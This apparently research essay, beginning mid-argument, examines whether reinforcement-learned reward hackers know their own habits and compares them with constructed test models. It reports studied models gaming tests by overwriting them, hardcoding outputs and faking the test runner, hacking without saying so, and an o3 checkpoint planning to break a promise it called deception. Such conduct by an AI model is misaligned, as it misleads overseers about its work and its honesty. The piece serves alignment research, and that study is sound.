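The argument also holds only if reinforcement learning produces self-ignorant models at all. Pan's rough estimate of 4.5% leaves this quite uncertain, and most of the evidence since then is about what models write while they misbehave, not what they believe about themselves.

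### How reward could leave a model ignorant or inform it

Suppose the coding assistant gets a reward whenever the tests pass. Its description of itself isn't graded, so nothing directly rewards making that description more accurate, and the assistant may keep the one it learned in character training. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the assistant understands what it is doing, so an edit that games the tests by accident gets the same reward as one the assistant planned.

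But the reward also reinforces the reasoning in successful attempts. If the assistant writes that it can't fix the bug and will change the test instead, it may have written the same plan thousands of times by the end of training. Even if it never writes the plan, it could learn about itself from the behavior alone, as GPT-4o did when it learned to take risks.

What the assistant writes during a task is good evidence about whether monitoring or a confession would work. It is weaker evidence about whether an interview would work, because in a fresh conversation the assistant may still describe itself as it did before training.

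### Rules that models learn but cannot state

Reinforcement learning can teach a skill that the model cannot explain. Emil Ryd and colleagues, in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on sorting, chess puzzles, a table-lookup task and an invented board game. In the game, each player has one piece on a 4×4 grid. The models were not told that a player can capture the other's piece only from certain squares, which form a checkerboard pattern.

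In the first experiments, the models learned from correct answers and had to respond without reasoning. They got better at every task, but their explanations of chess moves and of the board game did not improve as much, and they often invented rules. They could usually explain how they sorted lists, though ascending order is also the obvious guess. In a version of the lookup task that required adding two numbers, the models often stated the rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before training.

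The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train both models on the board game and let them reason before each move. Both learned the task, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible. When asked for the rules afterwards, Llama gave wrong ones, and gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know the game.

This is close to self-ignorance, and it persisted when the model could reason, unlike the self-ignorance of the early Qwen checkpoint. But the models may not have learned a general rule to report. Ryd and colleagues found that their models often did notably worse on slightly different tasks, such as inserting a number into a sorted list. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, so some of the failures may have had little to do with self-knowledge.

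A commenter on the post suggested why models can describe their appetite for risk but not these rules. A model might learn a behavior as a trait of its assistant persona, by taking on the character of a familiar kind of person. Or it might learn the behavior as an instinct, which it follows without the persona having any reason for it. Few people would see an invented table game and immediately know to subtract the numbers, so the model is more likely to learn that rule as an instinct. From the persona's point of view, its answers would be arbitrary choices that happen to be right. Such an instinct could work through preferences that enter the computation too late to affect the model's report.

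If the commenter is right, an assistant that learns to rewrite tests will probably know that it does so, because people who cheat on tests are a familiar type. Training is more likely to leave it unaware of a subtler habit, such as the harsher loan summaries in Smith and colleagues' example. However, an attitude to risk is also simpler than a procedure with several steps, and none of these experiments separates the effect of familiarity from that of complexity.

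### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version was trained to imitate recipes that used substitutes for these ingredients. Another was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward that increased with the number of these ingredients it left out. Neither version's prompts stated the rule.

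| Measurement | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out all five ingredients when choosing for itself | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it named as ones it avoids, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Named at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The models learned the rule about equally well, and the one trained with reinforcement learning was worst at reporting it. But the last row suggests that this model had learned to avoid the words themselves, and a model that rarely writes "garlic" can't easily report that it avoids garlic, whatever it believes. The original model's 0.48 doesn't reflect self-knowledge either, because that model had no such rule to report.

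Agarwal argues that the models kept access to the rule, because a model asked what it would use predicted the contents of its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy. Guessing from how often each ingredient appeared would give 77.4%. But this model used garlic in 81% of its recipes, which is incompatible with leaving out all five ingredients about nine times in ten, so it had probably not learned the rule.

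*Thinking About Thinking* (2025) compared supervised, preference and reinforcement training on other tasks and reached the opposite conclusion about awareness. Its models trained with reinforcement learning were more aware of the policies they had learned than its supervised models were, although their written reasoning often matched their final answers poorly. Agarwal's experiment is an unusually harsh test because its reward penalized the words that an accurate report would need. Most rewards for passing tests would not penalize those words, but a penalty for mentioning cheating in the reasoning might have a similar effect.

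### What reward hackers write while they hack

The most relevant natural cases are models that learned to cheat on coding tasks because cheating was rewarded. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied tasks with exploitable tests, without telling the models that the exploits existed. The models found many, including overwriting the tests, returning the expected outputs and replacing the program that runs the tests with one that always reports success.

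In most of its hacks on one large group of tasks, GPT-OSS considered how to solve the problem, wrote something like "but we can cheat", and then reasoned at length about how to cheat. Kimi mostly hardcoded the expected outputs, and the researchers never saw it say explicitly that it would cheat. GPT-OSS clearly knew at the time that it was cheating. Kimi may not have known that hardcoding the outputs was cheating, or it may have known and not said so.

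Neither model became broadly misaligned, although both did become misaligned after supervised training on narrow bad examples. Constructed models that rely on emergent misalignment may therefore have a much broader flaw than models that learn to hack through reinforcement learning, which weakens the premise that their behavior is the same.

Yudelson and Ivanov think that their models learned a set of exploits rather than a general drive to get reward. They suggest that a model with one or two universal hacks might see itself as a reward hacker, while a model with many different hacks might not form a single identity around them. They consider this explanation somewhat post hoc. If it is right, varied reinforcement learning could give models less self-knowledge than the uniform examples that builders of test models usually train on. The evaluations they list include questions about the models'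 goals and whether reward hacking is bad, but not about how often the models expect to hack.

Partway through training, they also added a strong warning against hacking to the prompt. Hacking dropped for a while and then recovered, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the warning. A model that had noticed the conflict might have argued with the rule, as Khursheed and colleagues' character-trained models did. These models may instead have learned to ignore the warning.

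In other experiments, models also exploited their rewards without saying so. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used reinforcement learning on questions where a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, pointed to a wrong answer that would earn the reward. After this training, 88% of an ordinary model's responses were hacks that it did not admit in its reasoning. The figure was 6% for a model that had first learned to acknowledge the influence of other cues.

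The second model acknowledged the new cues 94% of the time after reinforcement learning, so the ordinary model could probably have been trained to acknowledge them too. But the cues were visible in the prompt, so the second model could have learned to mention any suspicious cue without detecting whether it had affected the answer. The same uncertainty applies to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

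### How often ordinary agents notice

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven released agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without training them to hack. The agents built prediction models for small datasets, where a shortcut was available but not required. In one task, the same sources, such as individual users or devices, appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could average a source's known values instead of learning a relationship that would hold for new sources. Judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking.

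Two judges agreed that 681 runs were hacks. A third model then examined what the agents had written in those runs.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Raised only general concerns, such as overfitting | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
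| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

The first two rows total 404 runs, or 59.3%, so agents usually noticed the specific shortcut but questioned it much less often. An agent that reports averaging each source's values as a strength knows what it did, but it may be mistaken about the rule and think averaging is good modeling.

Telling the agents to avoid such shortcuts changed what they wrote more than what they did. Among matched runs that hacked with and without this instruction, 9.7% questioned the method without it and 26.5% did with it. The instruction may have led the agents to admit doubts they already had, or it may have taught them that the method was a problem, since it named several of the shortcuts.

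The results varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the method in 34.7% of its hacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1%. Kimi K2.5 showed no awareness in 16 of its 34 hacks. This version had not had Yudelson and Ivanov's training, so their Kimi model's silence may partly predate that training. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the agents tested, also judged awareness, and 28 of its 675 judgments were inconsistent with its own explanations.

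### Measuring reward-seeking without asking

To find out whether a natural model is wrong about itself, researchers need to measure its motives without relying on its self-report. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* for reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Their method, contrastive SDF, changes that belief and measures how the model's behavior responds.

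They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents saying that the grader prefers one coding style and the developer prefers the opposite. A second copy read documents with these preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, because a model might imitate such a description. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the gap is

gap = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(developer prefers it),

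where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The logit scale makes changes comparable when a style is already very common or very rare.

The opposing preference is necessary because a model that reads only about the grader's preference may assume that everyone else shares it. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a European regulation favored a certain style, inferred that the leadership wanted it too, and adopted it.

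Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across three coding styles and 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

They also tested honesty by having a model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and the last column gives the result of applying the formula to these rates.

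| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The model was sometimes aware of this. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an example, it planned to make a promise and break it, and called this explicit deception.

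Prompt-based tests did not show the same growth. When the researchers stated the parties' preferences in the prompt instead of training them in, the late checkpoint did not consistently favor the grader more than the early one. Five other prompt-based tests, including one that asked directly whom the model optimizes for, also did not rank the checkpoints consistently. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning changed the model's motives without updating its self-description. But the researchers offer another explanation, that later models more often reason about whether they are being tested and adjust their answers. Weaker instruction-following in the late checkpoint may also have contributed.

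A model that never mentions its grader may still represent it internally. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Such a model might be ignorant at the level of the assistant, but it would be a poor stand-in for one whose whole network lacks the information.

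The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also tested two reward hackers from Redwood Research, apparently the pair that Yudelson and Ivanov trained. On one coding style, the GPT-OSS hacker shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The Kimi hacker shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. The documents never mentioned the models' exploits, so Højmark and colleagues infer a broad tendency to satisfy graders. Yudelson and Ivanov thought their models had learned a toolkit of exploits, because the models often failed to look for exploits in unfamiliar settings. Both could be right, since a model can follow its grader's preferences when it knows them but not work hard to find new exploits.

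### Where constructed and natural models differ

| | Constructed models | Reward hackers from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Examples or documents that a builder wrote or selected | The model's own attempts, scored by a grader |
| Breadth | Usually one uniform flaw, sometimes followed by broad misalignment | Many exploits, used mostly on tasks like those in training |
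| Depth | Often a small adapter and a few passes through the data | Often a long run in which the behavior repeatedly earns reward |
| Reasoning | Absent, or edited by the builder | Varies from open plans to cheat to silence |

The source of the data can affect why a model doesn't know how it behaves. A model that learns to hack from rewards is more likely to have an outdated self-description than a planted false belief, and it may give up that description more easily. A confession method could therefore look worse when tested on a model with a planted belief than on one that learned to hack from rewards.

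It is harder to compare how deeply the behaviors are ingrained. Højmark and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to build three models, one meant to please users, one graders and one OpenAI's leadership. They acknowledge that this probably taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences. Before SDF, the models acted for their intended party 67% to 72% of the time. After SDF, they did so 37% to 46% of the time, still much more often than they acted for any other party. The reward hackers still hacked after SDF, but that result comes from a different test.

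A constructed flaw can also be very simple inside the network. Bozoukov and colleagues produced accurate self-reports of insecure code with a single vector. Nobody seems to have checked whether a habit from a long reinforcement learning run is equally simple. If it isn't, a tool that easily finds constructed flaws could miss those that reinforcement learning produces.

The reasoning in the training examples may have the largest effect on a model's self-knowledge. Højmark and colleagues rewrote this reasoning for their three models to present pleasing the chosen party as the model's own goal. The training included no direct questions about whom the model served, but the models named the right party in 82% to 99% of their answers to such questions. Builders of self-ignorant models instead remove any mention of the flaw, so their models should resemble the silent Kimi hacker more than the GPT-OSS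 one.

### Whether imperfect models are still useful

A constructed model doesn't have to match a natural one in every respect. Self-report fine-tuning, for example, should fail on any model without an accurate self-belief, whatever the cause. A test of such a method can therefore be informative even if the constructed model lacks that belief for a different reason than a natural one would.

Constructed models have helped researchers improve a method. Højmark and colleagues first tried changing the model's belief about one party at a time. They could see that this version gave the wrong answer because they knew whom each constructed model was meant to please. They could not have found this mistake with a natural model, because nobody would have known the right answer. They then added the opposing party, and the improved method showed the expected increase in two reward hackers that others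 had trained.

A builder who gets an unexpected result may not know whether the method or the model caused it. In tests with the improved method, the model built to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of that model. They have good reasons, including that the original GPT-OSS already favored the grader, but a researcher could use a similar explanation to dismiss a real failure of the method.

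The case for testing on constructed models is weakest when a method reads a model's internal activity or learns from many trained examples. An introspection adapter may detect traces of narrow fine-tuning that reinforcement learning would not leave. Good results on constructed models would then make the adapter look more reliable than it is. For these methods, success on a constructed model is weak evidence until someone repeats it on a natural one.

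### Experiments that would decide

The quickest experiment would use Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which they have released along with some intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could measure how often each checkpoint hacks, then ask it in a fresh conversation how often it expects to hack and how often AI models in general do. If GPT-OSS's forecast for itself rises during training while Kimi's stays low, a model may learn that it hacks by writing about the exploits. If both stay low, planning to cheat during a task does not give a model accurate knowledge of its habits. Researchers would still need to apply the tests for concealment to low forecasts, since a model that has learned to please graders may expect a confession to score badly.

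A second experiment would compare the two kinds of training directly. Researchers could collect the GPT-OSS hacker's successful cheats, delete every remark about cheating from the reasoning, and fine-tune the original model on the result. They could train another copy on the unedited transcripts. After adjusting the training so that all three models hack equally often, they would have:

- the natural hacker, which learned from rewards
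- a copy that imitates its hacks and its reasoning
- a copy that imitates only its hacks.

If the natural hacker and the full copy have the same amount of self-knowledge, the training method matters less than what the reasoning contains. If the natural hacker has less self-knowledge than either copy, builders who rely on supervised examples are probably making their test models too self-aware.

Researchers should then run confession training, lie detectors and introspection adapters on all three models, and on a fourth with an implanted false self-description. The argument for constructed models holds only if methods that do better on them also do better on natural models, including at least a few with different flaws, though the scores can differ. If the adapter beats confession training on every constructed model but loses on the natural hackers, developers who followed the laboratory results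 would choose the wrong method.

To test the trait-or-instinct hypothesis, researchers could reward rules that are equally simple but differ in familiarity. One model might learn to choose the riskier option, and another to choose the option with more vowels. If both learn equally fast but only the first can state its rule, familiarity matters. They could repeat this with two ways of cheating on a test, one that people commonly use and one that nobody has a name for.

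Contrastive SDF could also reveal whether a reward-seeking model knows how much its honesty depends on its grader. Researchers could ask the original late o3 checkpoint how often it would break the promise if the grader rewarded completion, and how often it would if the grader rewarded honesty. Its measured rates under the two graders differ by 78 percentage points, while the early checkpoint's differ by 16. If the late checkpoint predicts no larger a difference than the early one does, reinforcement learning may have changed its motives without changing its beliefs about them. Because later models are more likely to suspect a test, researchers should also ask each checkpoint to predict the behavior of an unnamed model with the same training history. If a checkpoint predicts a low difference for itself but an accurate one for the unnamed model, that would point to concealment or a false belief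 about itself, rather than a general inability to predict the effects of such training.
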